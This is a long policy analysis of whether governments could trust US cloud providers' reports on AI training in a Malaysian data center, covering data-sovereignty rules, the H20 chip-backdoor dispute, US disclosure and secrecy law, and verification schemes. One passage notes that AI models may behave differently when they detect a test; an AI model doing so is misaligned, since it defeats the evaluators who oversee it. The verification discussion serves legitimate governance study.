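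India wants to be able to give companies orders itself. In 2018 its central bank required companies to store payment data only in India, saying it needed "unfettered supervisory access". In 2021 it judged that Mastercard had not complied and barred the company from taking on new customers in India for almost a year. Losing service became a concern too in July 2025, when Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. By that October, India had moved the email accounts of about 1.2 million central government employees to a system from Zoho, an Indian software company. But India is still trying to attract foreign cloud companies, and its 2026 budget offered them a tax holiday until 2047 if they serve customers worldwide from Indian data centers.

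Brazil's federal government keeps much of its data with two state-owned companies, Serpro and Dataprev, which offer a "government cloud" in their own data centers using technology from American suppliers. This resembles the S3NS model, with the state in Thales's role. Brazilian courts have also shown that they can make an American company comply. In 2024 the Supreme Court blocked the social network X for more than a month, until it paid its fines and named a legal representative in the country. A Brazilian court might well punish a cloud company's local branch for a false statement about AI, but it would first have to discover that the statement was false, and a data center in Johor is outside its jurisdiction.

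Malaysia has gone further in accepting American terms. It introduced a permit rule for AI chips after American complaints about smuggling, and in an October 2025 trade agreement with the United States it committed to align with American export controls. The government has also been careful about Chinese alternatives. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on Huawei's chips, and her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei the next day. These steps don't show that Malaysian officials believe what American companies report. Officials want the data centers in Johor, which need American chips, and for now reporting to Washington is a condition of getting those chips.

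The Gulf states have struck the same bargain more openly. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or the equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The approvals were conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", so the two companies knowingly report on themselves to Washington. Saudi Arabia also sees a business opportunity in other governments' distrust. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft law that would let foreign governments keep data in Saudi data centers under their own countries' laws, an arrangement often called a data embassy.

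Officials in different countries would therefore respond differently to a statement about Johor. A Swiss official might ask whether the provider could read the workload at all. An Indian regulator would want the power to demand the records. A Malaysian or Emirati official might accept the statement without much argument, as long as the next shipment of chips arrived, but that acceptance would be evidence of bargaining power rather than trust.

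### Local industry's interest in the rules

American officials and companies respond to the European rules by arguing that talk of sovereignty protects local firms from better competitors. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) notes that some stakeholders, mostly from outside the EU, call the bill discriminatory.

They have plenty of evidence about motives. The Senate inquiry that questioned Carniaux also wanted a general preference for European suppliers in all public purchasing, modelled on the Buy American Act. Members of the European Parliament want the bill to help Europe's own technology industry "grow and compete globally", according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). European providers' share of their home cloud market has fallen from about 29 percent in 2017, according to Commission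 figures in Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026).

Connect Europe (2026), the telecom operators' lobby, welcomes the bill and asks for measures that "create real market opportunities for European providers". But it urges caution about applying the mandatory requirements to private critical operators, according to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements*. Telecom companies sell cloud services and also run critical networks, and they seem to support the rules more when others have to follow them.

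None of this disproves the legal worry, which Microsoft's own witness conceded even though he had no interest in helping French competitors. If France had wanted only to protect its industry, it could have excluded all American technology from sensitive work. Instead it lets S3NS and Bleu qualify, and part of what their customers pay presumably goes to Google and Microsoft.

The reply is stronger against the remedy, a limit on foreign shareholders, which is a crude way to measure who can give a company orders. OVHcloud, a French-owned provider with SecNumCloud-qualified services, has a Canadian subsidiary, and in September 2025 an Ontario court upheld an order for it to produce account data held in France, Britain and Australia. A test that followed the risk would cover where a provider does business and who can operate its systems, as well as who owns its shares.

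French ministries have not always treated the danger as pressing, either. In 2019 the government chose Microsoft to host its national health data platform, supposedly for two years. Documents obtained by the French Senate inquiry suggested that a French alternative met the security requirements but would have cost more and taken five to eight months longer. Microsoft was still hosting the platform six years later. The education ministry later signed a large contract for Microsoft products, although officials had recently told regional education authorities to stop deploying Microsoft's and Google's office suites. These governments do discount American assurances, but often not enough to accept the extra cost and delay of an alternative. Under an AI agreement, governments that publicly distrust the reports might likewise accept them because nothing better is ready.

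SecNumCloud certifies protection from foreign governments and would not verify a company's reports about AI workloads. Suppose Thales ran the Johor data center to this French standard. Auditors would check the shareholders, the staff's access rights and the barriers between Thales and its American supplier every year. As in a SOC 2 audit, they would not have to find out whether a customer had trained a prohibited model there. The EU's four proposed levels and the Swiss encryption test also deal with protection from foreign governments, and neither tests whether a report about AI workloads is true.

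## Why China has more reason to doubt them, and what it has accepted instead

Neutral states mostly worry about what American companies might reveal about them. A Swiss hospital can keep its patients' files from the US government by encrypting them and holding the key. China can protect its own files in the same way, but it would also need to know what a rival's companies had left out of their reports. Encryption wouldn't reveal, for example, whether an American laboratory had trained a prohibited model in Johor.

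Chinese officials would worry most about a training run that the US government had approved, and the government might not need a secret order to keep it quiet. A company can agree to keep classified work secret as an ordinary contract term. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion since December 2022, so Chinese officials would be relying on the US military's suppliers to report work that the military wanted to hide.

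American companies also have to identify Chinese customers for the US government. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October that Chinese AI companies get about 24 percent of their computing power by renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centers, according to 정 (2026), in *"中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*. It expected this rented capacity to grow from the equivalent of 1 million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later, nearly a third of the Chinese total, if the trend before BIS's November rule continued. Nvidia had begun to restrict these rentals even before the rule by requiring 51 percent of its overseas cloud partners' business to be non-Chinese, according to Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

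A more detailed report on who ran what in Johor would therefore help Washington find Chinese tenants and help Beijing find American violations. It would also give those tenants another reason to hide who owns them, which would make the report less accurate.

Beijing reacted to the BIS rule within a day. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Both ministries objected to the rule's reach and its effect on trade, but neither discussed whether the companies' reports would be accurate, so their statements are weak evidence of what Beijing thinks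 about that.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip

China has already publicly asked an American chip company to prove that its product was safe. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market and gave it less computing power than its best chips to stay within US export limits. The Trump administration blocked sales in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the chip's security risks and told it to submit "relevant proof materials", according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

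The regulator was asking about backdoors, hidden features that would let an outsider get into a chip or control it. It published no test that found one. It cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American experts who, it said, had disclosed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) adds that a week earlier, the White House's AI Action Plan had proposed exploring location checks on advanced chips. This suggests that Washington had a reason to want such features and that Nvidia might be able to build them, but it isn't evidence that the H20 had any.

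Nvidia told a Chinese newspaper the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. Its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* repeats the denial and argues that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers. The argument is sensible, and Nvidia would lose a great deal of business if anyone found a backdoor. But outsiders can't easily check the company's denial, much as they can't easily check a statement that no prohibited training took place in Johor.

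Beijing's later decisions suggest that it didn't rely on Nvidia's assurances for sensitive work. In August 2025 the authorities discouraged companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security purposes, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). By November they had told new data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, according to a Reuters report in Free Malaysia Today, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Reuters' two sources were unsure whether the guidance applied nationwide.

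Elsewhere, Beijing was more flexible. In August 2026 it let ByteDance and Tencent import some of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chips under case-by-case licenses, although most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, as James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia said in November that it would stop selling the H200 to China, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026). If Beijing had been certain that Nvidia's chips had backdoors, it probably would not have admitted any. It seems to have thought the risk acceptable for a shopping or video company but not for a ministry. The restrictions also helped Huawei sell chips.

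In 2023, China's regulator took about seven weeks to fail the American memory-chip maker Micron in a security review. The decision shut Micron's products out of critical infrastructure, but the regulator never published its technical findings. If, under an AI agreement, China accused an American cloud company of filing a false report and offered as little evidence, Brazil would have no good way to tell whether the accusation was true.

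### Azure and AWS under Chinese operators

Inside its own borders, China has found a way to use American cloud technology without relying much on American assurances. Chinese companies run it. Chinese telecom rules have long restricted foreign ownership of cloud services, so Microsoft and Amazon license their technology to local operators:

| Service | Operator | Who holds customers' data | What the American company keeps |
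|---|---|---|---|
| Azure in China | 21Vianet, through its subsidiary Shanghai Blue Cloud | 21Vianet | The software, its updates and the brand |
| AWS Beijing region | Sinnet | Sinnet | The software, its updates and the brand |
| AWS Ningxia region | NWCD (Ningxia Western Cloud Data) | NWCD | The software, its updates and the brand |

Azure opened to Chinese customers on these terms in 2014. A customer signs a contract with 21Vianet and needs a separate account, since an ordinary Azure account doesn't work there. Microsoft says its engineers can access the service only when 21Vianet lets them, to fix a particular problem and under 21Vianet's supervision.

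Amazon went further in 2017 and sold the physical equipment of its Beijing region to Sinnet for up to 2 billion yuan, about $300 million. It explained that Chinese law barred foreign companies from owning or operating some of the technology involved, and said it still owned the intellectual property. China has since loosened the rules a little through a pilot scheme that began in 2024 and allows full foreign ownership of data centers in a few zones.

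France's S3NS and Bleu follow much the same plan, about a decade later. The Chinese version is less strict about shareholders than SecNumCloud; 21Vianet's parent company has traded on Nasdaq since 2011. Beijing has less need of an ownership test because it has direct power over the people and buildings. It can inspect Sinnet's data halls, demand its records and punish managers who lie. The Data Security Law of 2021 also forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. If an American judge ordered Microsoft to produce a Chinese customer's files, Microsoft would need 21Vianet's cooperation, which 21Vianet could not legally give without that approval.

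The operators still run software that Microsoft and Amazon wrote. China has tried to reduce the risk by inspecting the code. In 2003 it joined a Microsoft program that shows governments the Windows source code, and in 2016 Microsoft opened a center in Beijing where officials could examine its products. Reading the source code isn't enough, though, because an inspector also has to establish that the running software was built from that code, and updates keep changing the software.

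Supervising a more expert outsider is hard too. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon systems while Americans with security clearances supervised them. The Americans, called "digital escorts", often lacked the skill to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft stopped using the China-based engineers for this work within days, and the Pentagon banned the practice. 21Vianet's staff may be better qualified than the escorts, but the US government clearly didn't think this kind of supervision was enough for its own sensitive systems.

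China couldn't extend the arrangement to Johor. Microsoft and Amazon accepted Chinese operators because they had no other way into a very large market, and Beijing has no comparable leverage over companies that build in Malaysia. Washington would probably refuse to license the chips for a Chinese-run site. Buying foreign-made servers wouldn't solve the problem, because, as Morrison Foerster points out, BIS's control on data centers serving Chinese companies still applies to US-origin chips built into foreign equipment. American laboratories would also be very unlikely to put their most valuable models in a building run by Sinnet.

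Even if all of them agreed, Beijing would learn only about that building. An American laboratory could still break the agreement by using a data center in Texas.

### Would Washington believe Alibaba?

Suppose the Johor data center belonged to Alibaba, which has run data centers in Malaysia since 2017, and Alibaba stated that no prohibited training had taken place there. Washington would almost certainly not accept the statement. In October 2026 it ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese companies' AI products. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports the order from Beijing's side. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military, which Alibaba denied. Washington would be even less likely to accept such a statement from Huawei, which has been on a US trade blacklist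 since 2019.

American officials would also have a legal argument, similar to the one Europeans make about Microsoft and the US government. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they know about it. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical help to the police and state security agencies. Alibaba's headquarters in Hangzhou controls its foreign business, so Beijing could order it to change a report about Malaysia.

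Chinese companies also have reason to be careful about what they tell foreigners. In late 2021 an Alibaba engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used software tool, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the tool, as security researchers normally do. China's industry ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry as well.

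Marco Rubio's reply that American judges control what officials can demand is somewhat persuasive. Microsoft was able to fight its own government in court over the Dublin emails, while it's hard to imagine Alibaba suing the Ministry of State Security.

Huawei tried to answer the point in 2018 by giving the US telecom regulator an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which concluded that Chinese law doesn't authorize the government to make equipment companies plant backdoors. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied that legal limits mean little if nobody can enforce them against the security agencies. He seems to be right. An American company has a realistic chance of resisting an unlawful order, so a report from Microsoft should carry somewhat more weight than one from Alibaba, at least with a neutral reader.

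But Chinese officials have reasons to think the difference wouldn't protect them. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked showed that the US National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's servers, and American agencies don't generally need a judge's approval to spy on foreigners abroad. A judge might never review a secret training run for the Pentagon either, if the company had agreed to it in a contract.

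The two governments also differ in how well they could check a report. Washington controls the supply of Nvidia chips and collects records of where they go. It expects to have 20 export control officers abroad by the end of 2026, up from eight a year earlier, and wants 65 by the end of 2027, according to 정. If Alibaba understated how many Nvidia chips it used in Malaysia, Washington would have a fair chance of noticing. It would know much less about a data center full of Huawei chips. China has the same problem with nearly every American data center, because American companies don't buy their AI chips from China.

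### What Chinese officials and scholars have written

The Chinese government has published very little about how anyone would verify an AI agreement. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, but does not specify who would review it. When Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, he asked for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no inspections or compliance reports.

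Beijing may not want an agreement that would need US cloud companies' compliance reports. According to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea of a slowdown as "fearmongering" when American AI executives called for one in September. *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* (Kimmel) notes that Chinese state media have also accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

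Dong Ting, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that, from Beijing's perspective, an evaluation system built on American companies' closed models "cannot be separated from the interests of those companies". She also grants that a Chinese safety pledge without outside verification would do little to reassure Washington.

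Dong wants third parties to run tests that others can repeat, and AI systems to keep records that reveal tampering and aren't held only by the developer. She doesn't think the two governments have to trust each other first. She argues that verification has to be continuous because models change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test. The yearly certificates that cloud companies already supply would fall well short of this. Dong is writing about model safety, though, and a company that secretly trained a model wouldn't submit it for testing.

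*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, comes closer to the problem in Johor. It turns broad goals into specific, checkable claims and considers three ways of checking them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It warns that some of the mechanisms are much less mature than others. Two of its authors, Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, are established Chinese scholars of international relations. Their participation shows that Chinese academics can discuss the subject openly with foreigners, but it doesn't commit the government to anything.

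China's history with arms control is probably a better guide to what its officials would accept. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. Saudi officials inspected the ship in port with American technical advisers present and found none. Washington didn't apologize, and Chinese writers still bring the case up. A few years later, in talks on a nuclear test ban, China opposed letting countries use their own intelligence to trigger inspections. The final treaty allows this, but 30 of the 51 members of its executive council must approve each inspection. So China has accepted intrusive verification when other countries share control of it. It would probably resist a system in which Washington makes the accusations and American companies supply the evidence.

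### Reports that Beijing could check

China could still get some use from an American company's report if the report were specific enough to compare with what China already knew. Its analysts could check almost nothing in a statement that "no prohibited training took place", but they could check many details in a list of every data hall with its number of chips and monthly electricity use. China's large fleet of imaging satellites can show new buildings and cooling equipment, and its intelligence agencies have other sources.

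Suppose a company falsifies *k* entries in such a list, and China has a probability *q* of independently knowing the truth about each one. If those chances are independent, the probability that China catches at least one false entry is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If *q* is 10 percent, China would have about a 65 percent chance of catching a company that falsified ten entries, but only a 10 percent chance if the company falsified one. A careful company would be caught even less often, because it would lie only about things that satellites and spies were unlikely to see, such as what a training run computed. Beijing might also catch a lie and keep quiet, because an accusation could reveal its source.

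The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, used declarations in roughly this way. Under the New START treaty, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their nuclear forces and carried out 328 inspections on each other's territory, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Governments made those declarations, so a false one would have been a breach by the state. If Microsoft issued a false report, the US government could blame the company, so China would have good reason to ask the US government to sign the report too.

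It would also have to offer something in return. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint makes sense for either country only if it is confident enough that the other is also restrained. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the earlier proposal as a system for notifying each other of incidents that threaten national security. This is a start, but honest incident reports wouldn't show that the compliance reports were honest. A government usually wants its rival to hear about an accident that could hurt them both, but it has much less reason to be candid about a secret training run.

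Reciprocal compliance reports could begin in a third country. Malaysia could require Microsoft and Alibaba to fill in the same form for their data centers there and send copies to both Washington and Beijing. Each government could test the form on its own company. If Chinese officials knew that Alibaba had run a large training job and saw that its form didn't reveal it, they would know that Microsoft could hide one just as easily.

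Beijing would probably object mainly that Alibaba's form would also show Washington where Chinese companies were using Nvidia chips. To get China to take part, the United States might have to promise not to use the forms to enforce its export controls, and China would have to believe it.

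## What US law can make a company disclose, withhold or do

European officials, the State Department and the cloud companies all cite American law, but they are often arguing about different powers. The US government might make a company hand over data, keep quiet about something, stop serving a customer, or state something false. These groups argue most about handing over data, but that would do the least damage to the reliability of a report about what ran in Johor.

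American law applies to the operators of much of the world's computing. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, catalogued 775 data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 percent of the total investment and 56 percent of the investment in projects with reported AI uses. The figures are rough because the data stop in late 2024 and more than a third of the investment had no identifiable operator. International law lets a government claim authority over its own companies' conduct abroad, so both Malaysia and the United States can give orders about an American company's data center in Johor.

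### A CLOUD Act demand, step by step

Suppose the FBI is investigating a Brazilian company that rents AI chips in Johor from an American provider. The CLOUD Act added section 2713 to a 1986 law on stored communications. That section, reproduced in FindLaw's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, requires a provider to meet its existing duties to preserve and disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The act doesn't give the FBI a new kind of warrant.

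A court would first look at whether the company controls the files, meaning that it can get them, legally or in practice. If engineers in Seattle can retrieve them from Johor, the court will probably find that the company has control, even if a Malaysian subsidiary owns the servers. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud*, a law review article, argues that the design of the cloud can change the result. It distinguishes clouds that scatter a customer's data across countries, clouds that keep it in one place, and "Data Trust" clouds, in which a separate company controls access. S3NS in France and 21Vianet in China are close to the Data Trust design.

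The FBI then needs the right legal document, which depends on what it wants. Section 2703, which the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* sets out, has roughly three tiers:

- A subpoena gets the customer's name, address, session times, types of service and source of payment.
- A court order gets other records, probably including how many chips the customer rented. The FBI must give specific facts showing that the records matter to a criminal investigation.
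- A warrant gets content. The 1986 wording covers material "created by means of computer processing" of what a customer sent in, so it may well cover a model that the customer trained.

A subpoena, which usually needs no judge's approval, therefore gets much of what a know-your-customer check collects.

Under the CLOUD Act's own procedure, a provider has 14 days to ask a judge to cancel or narrow a demand for data. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is neither American nor living in the United States, and that complying would risk breaking the law of a qualifying foreign government. The judge can grant the request only after finding that complying would break that law, that the customer fits that description, and that the interests of justice favor the provider. The judge weighs both countries' interests, the likely penalties abroad and whether investigators could get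 the evidence another way. While the request is pending, the provider must preserve the data but usually doesn't have to hand it over.

To qualify, a government must have a data access agreement with the United States and give providers similar rights under its own law. Canada has been negotiating an agreement since 2022 but still has none, according to the law firm Osler. If a US request conflicted with Brazilian or Malaysian law, the provider could appeal only to comity. A judge would then weigh how important and specific the request was, where the information came from, whether it could be obtained another way, and which country's interests would suffer more.

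In 2019 a US federal judge held three Chinese banks in contempt, with fines of $50,000 a day each, for withholding records in a North Korea sanctions investigation. The banks argued that Chinese law forbade them to comply, but they lost on appeal.

If the provider loses too, the FBI gets a copy of the Brazilian company's files. That could be very damaging to the company, but the original records stay in Johor. Neither section 2703 nor section 2713 lets the FBI tell the provider to delete a job from its logs or change a number in a report. Agents can also order a provider to preserve records, which might help a later inspector. The CLOUD Act mainly threatens confidentiality. But a more detailed compliance report would require more detailed records, which would give American investigators more to demand.

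### Section 702 after its repeal

American intelligence agencies have had a broader power under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). They use it to collect the communications of foreigners they reasonably believe are outside the United States. They don't have to suspect a target of a crime, and a special court approves the general rules each year but not each target. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

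Once the court approves the rules, the government sends written directives to providers, which include telecom, email and cloud companies. In 2024, after judges ruled that one company, reportedly a data center operator, fell outside the definition of a provider, Congress expanded it to include most other service businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. A firm that only runs a data center's building could therefore receive a directive.

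The directive requires the company to provide the necessary information, facilities or assistance in a way that keeps the collection secret. The company can challenge the directive before the FISA court, and the government can ask the same court to enforce it. If the company still refuses, the court can hold it in contempt.

Congress let Section 702 lapse on June 12, 2026, but that didn't end collection under it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing directives and the companies' protections from lawsuits remain in force until the directives expire. The court approved the latest rules on March 17, 2026, according to the Brennan Center, so collection can continue until March 2027. Yahoo tested a similar arrangement in 2008 by refusing a directive after an earlier surveillance law had lapsed, but the court ruled that the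 directive was still valid.

Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew Section 702 before the new Congress begins, while Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms. By November 18, negotiators hadn't decided whether to include the renewal in the annual defense bill. The main reform under debate would require a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications, which wouldn't protect people in Malaysia or China.

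If Congress doesn't renew the law, the agencies will generally need a separate FISA order for each target after March. They would have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. That requirement would protect a private Brazilian company quite well, but probably not a Chinese state-owned one, since FISA's definition of a foreign power includes entities that a foreign government directs and controls. The agencies also spy abroad under other authorities, without asking a company for help.

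Like the CLOUD Act, Section 702 lets the agencies get information from a company but doesn't authorize them to rewrite its workload records. But the directives are secret, as are many criminal demands.

### Secret orders and the sentence "no government interfered"

A judge can attach a nondisclosure order to a warrant, subpoena or court order if disclosure might endanger someone, lead a suspect to destroy evidence or seriously harm an investigation. *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* (2018), the chapter of the U.S. criminal code that contains this rule, also lets the FBI demand certain subscriber and billing records for counterintelligence without going to a judge first. The FBI can itself require the company to keep the demand secret, though the company can ask a court to review that requirement.

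Suppose the Johor report ends with "No government interfered with this data center." Any large American provider is probably under some secrecy order at any given time. If the provider had just given the FBI a tenant's files, its lawyers might consider the statement false, but removing it could reveal the demand. The safest policy would be never to sign such a statement, and Brazil could then infer nothing from its absence.

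Some companies have tried publishing a "warrant canary", a routine statement that they have received no secret orders of a certain kind, and they stop publishing it when one arrives. American courts don't seem to have settled whether the government can make a company keep publishing a canary after it becomes false. Canaries also suit small companies better than hyperscalers, which receive so many orders that they would already have had to drop theirs.

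The narrower statement "No government asked us to change or leave out anything in this report" would be more useful. An ordinary demand for a tenant's files wouldn't make it false. A nondisclosure order would bar the company from revealing the demand, but the company could normally still list the tenant, the number of chips and the dates.

The bigger danger is a workload that is itself secret, such as a classified Pentagon job. An employee who revealed it could go to prison, so the company would have to leave it out of the report or refuse to send one.

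Israel apparently took the risk of secret orders seriously. *Israel/OPT*, a Guardian investigation (Davies and Abraham, 2025), reports that when Israel negotiated Project Nimbus, its $1.2 billion cloud contract with Google and Amazon, it demanded a secret warning if a foreign court made the companies surrender its data and forbade them to say so. The company would send the warning as a small payment to the Israeli government, based on the dialing code of the country that had received the data. For the US, whose code is +1, the company would pay 1,000 shekels, according to *'No restrictions' and a secret 'wink'* in Pearls and Irritations.

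Both companies denied legal wrongdoing in statements to Android Authority. Google said that it wouldn't evade its obligations under US law and that a government's request for proposals doesn't necessarily match the final contract. Amazon said it had no process for getting around lawful secrecy orders. It isn't publicly known whether either company ever sent such a payment.

According to the reporting, even a close American ally with a large contract may not have been satisfied with the companies' usual promise to notify customers when the law allows. Brazil probably couldn't copy the payment code, because it works only if the company is willing to defy an American order, and prosecutors who have read about it can ask a judge to forbid it explicitly. Even if the code worked, Brazil would learn only that someone had taken data, not whether the company had omitted a training run.

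### The June 2026 ban and two disputed cutoffs

The US government can quickly make a company stop serving foreigners, as it did on June 12 when it ordered Anthropic to bar them from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order gave no specific details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied, and because it couldn't quickly separate foreigners from Americans, it shut the models off for everyone.

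The government didn't publish the order, so lawyers had to guess at its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identified a power concerning weapons of mass destruction as the probable basis. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) later attributed the order instead to a power over emerging technologies and a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The letter also treated remote use of a model as an export, contrary to three advisory opinions still on BIS's website. A foreign ministry reading those opinions on June 11 would have concluded that Washington probably lacked this power.

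On June 26 the Commerce Department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). A customer with employees in Canada had meanwhile sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its legal authority.

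The ban was disruptive but involved no deception, since Anthropic announced it the same day and published its objections. The same kind of power could still affect compliance reports. Export law covers some technical information as well as chips, and a report detailed enough to be useful might contain some of it. BIS could plausibly tell a cloud company that it needed a license to send the report to Beijing, though Beijing would at least notice that the report hadn't arrived.

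People disagree about how much government pressure lay behind two other cutoffs. In February 2025, the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, which made it illegal for American companies to provide services to him. In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court and had been in contact with it throughout the process that led to Khan's "disconnection". It is unclear whether Microsoft or the court made the decision. Either way, the sanctions gave Microsoft a strong reason to want Khan's account gone, even though no specific order to remove it is publicly known.

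Microsoft cut off service to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner, after EU sanctions. Nayara sued in Delhi, saying Microsoft had acted unilaterally because neither US nor Indian law required the cutoff. Microsoft restored access within days and said little about its reasons, except that it was talking to the EU about keeping the service running. European law may have bound its European subsidiaries, or its lawyers may have been cautious. Either explanation gives an Indian official reason to worry, because pressure from the strictest country a company operates in can affect its customers elsewhere, and the company can do more than any country's law requires.

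### Could Washington order a company to lie?

No published US statute appears to let an official order a company to send a foreign government a false report. The CLOUD Act requires disclosure, nondisclosure orders require silence, and export controls mostly forbid transactions. The duty to keep Section 702 collection secret perhaps comes closest to allowing this. If Brazil asked a company whether it had helped to spy on a tenant, a US government lawyer might argue that only a denial would keep the secret, though declining to comment seems a much more natural way to comply.

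The First Amendment would make an order to report false figures hard to defend. The Supreme Court has often held that the government can't force people to express views they reject, but it allows more room for rules that make companies state plain facts, as food labels do. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a law review note, applies this distinction to reports on AI. Lu argues that the government can probably require cloud companies to report objective figures, such as processing power used or training time, but that forcing them to build decryption tools would probably be compelled speech. Lu discusses reports to the US government, but the same reasoning applies to reports to other governments. If officials may compel a figure because it's factual, they lose that justification when the figure is false. National security is a strong reason for restricting speech, but a judge would probably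 ask why silence wouldn't protect the secret just as well.

In 2016, the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple argued that this was compelled speech, but the FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so no appeals court ruled on the argument.

This protection has gaps, because the company must choose to use it and the case might take place in secret. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, even if they are closely tied to American organizations. If a Malaysian subsidiary signs the Johor report, US government lawyers could argue that it has no such rights, though its American parent could still object to an order addressed to the parent.

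China could also reasonably doubt that the published law shows everything the US government can order. The FISA court secretly accepted a reading of the Patriot Act that allowed the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, and the public learned of it only from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. An order to lie to China might rest on a legal opinion that nobody outside the government had seen. This is speculation, but China can't rule it out by reading statutes.

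The government may not need an order, because companies can agree to deceive. In the early 1970s, Howard Hughes's business empire gave the CIA a cover story that a ship, the Glomar Explorer, would mine the seabed. The CIA used the ship to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. In 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company, and they rigged many of its encryption machines. The company sold machines to more than 100 governments, including those of Brazil, India and Malaysia.

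Neither company was much like Microsoft. Hughes's company was private, and the CIA owned half of Crypto AG. A hyperscaler has many more employees who could expose a lie, and many foreign customers who would be angry about it. But given these cases, it is unreasonable to assume that a company would make a false statement only under a legal order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI disclosed the request and may have had good safety reasons to agree, but its decision shows that officials can achieve a lot by asking.

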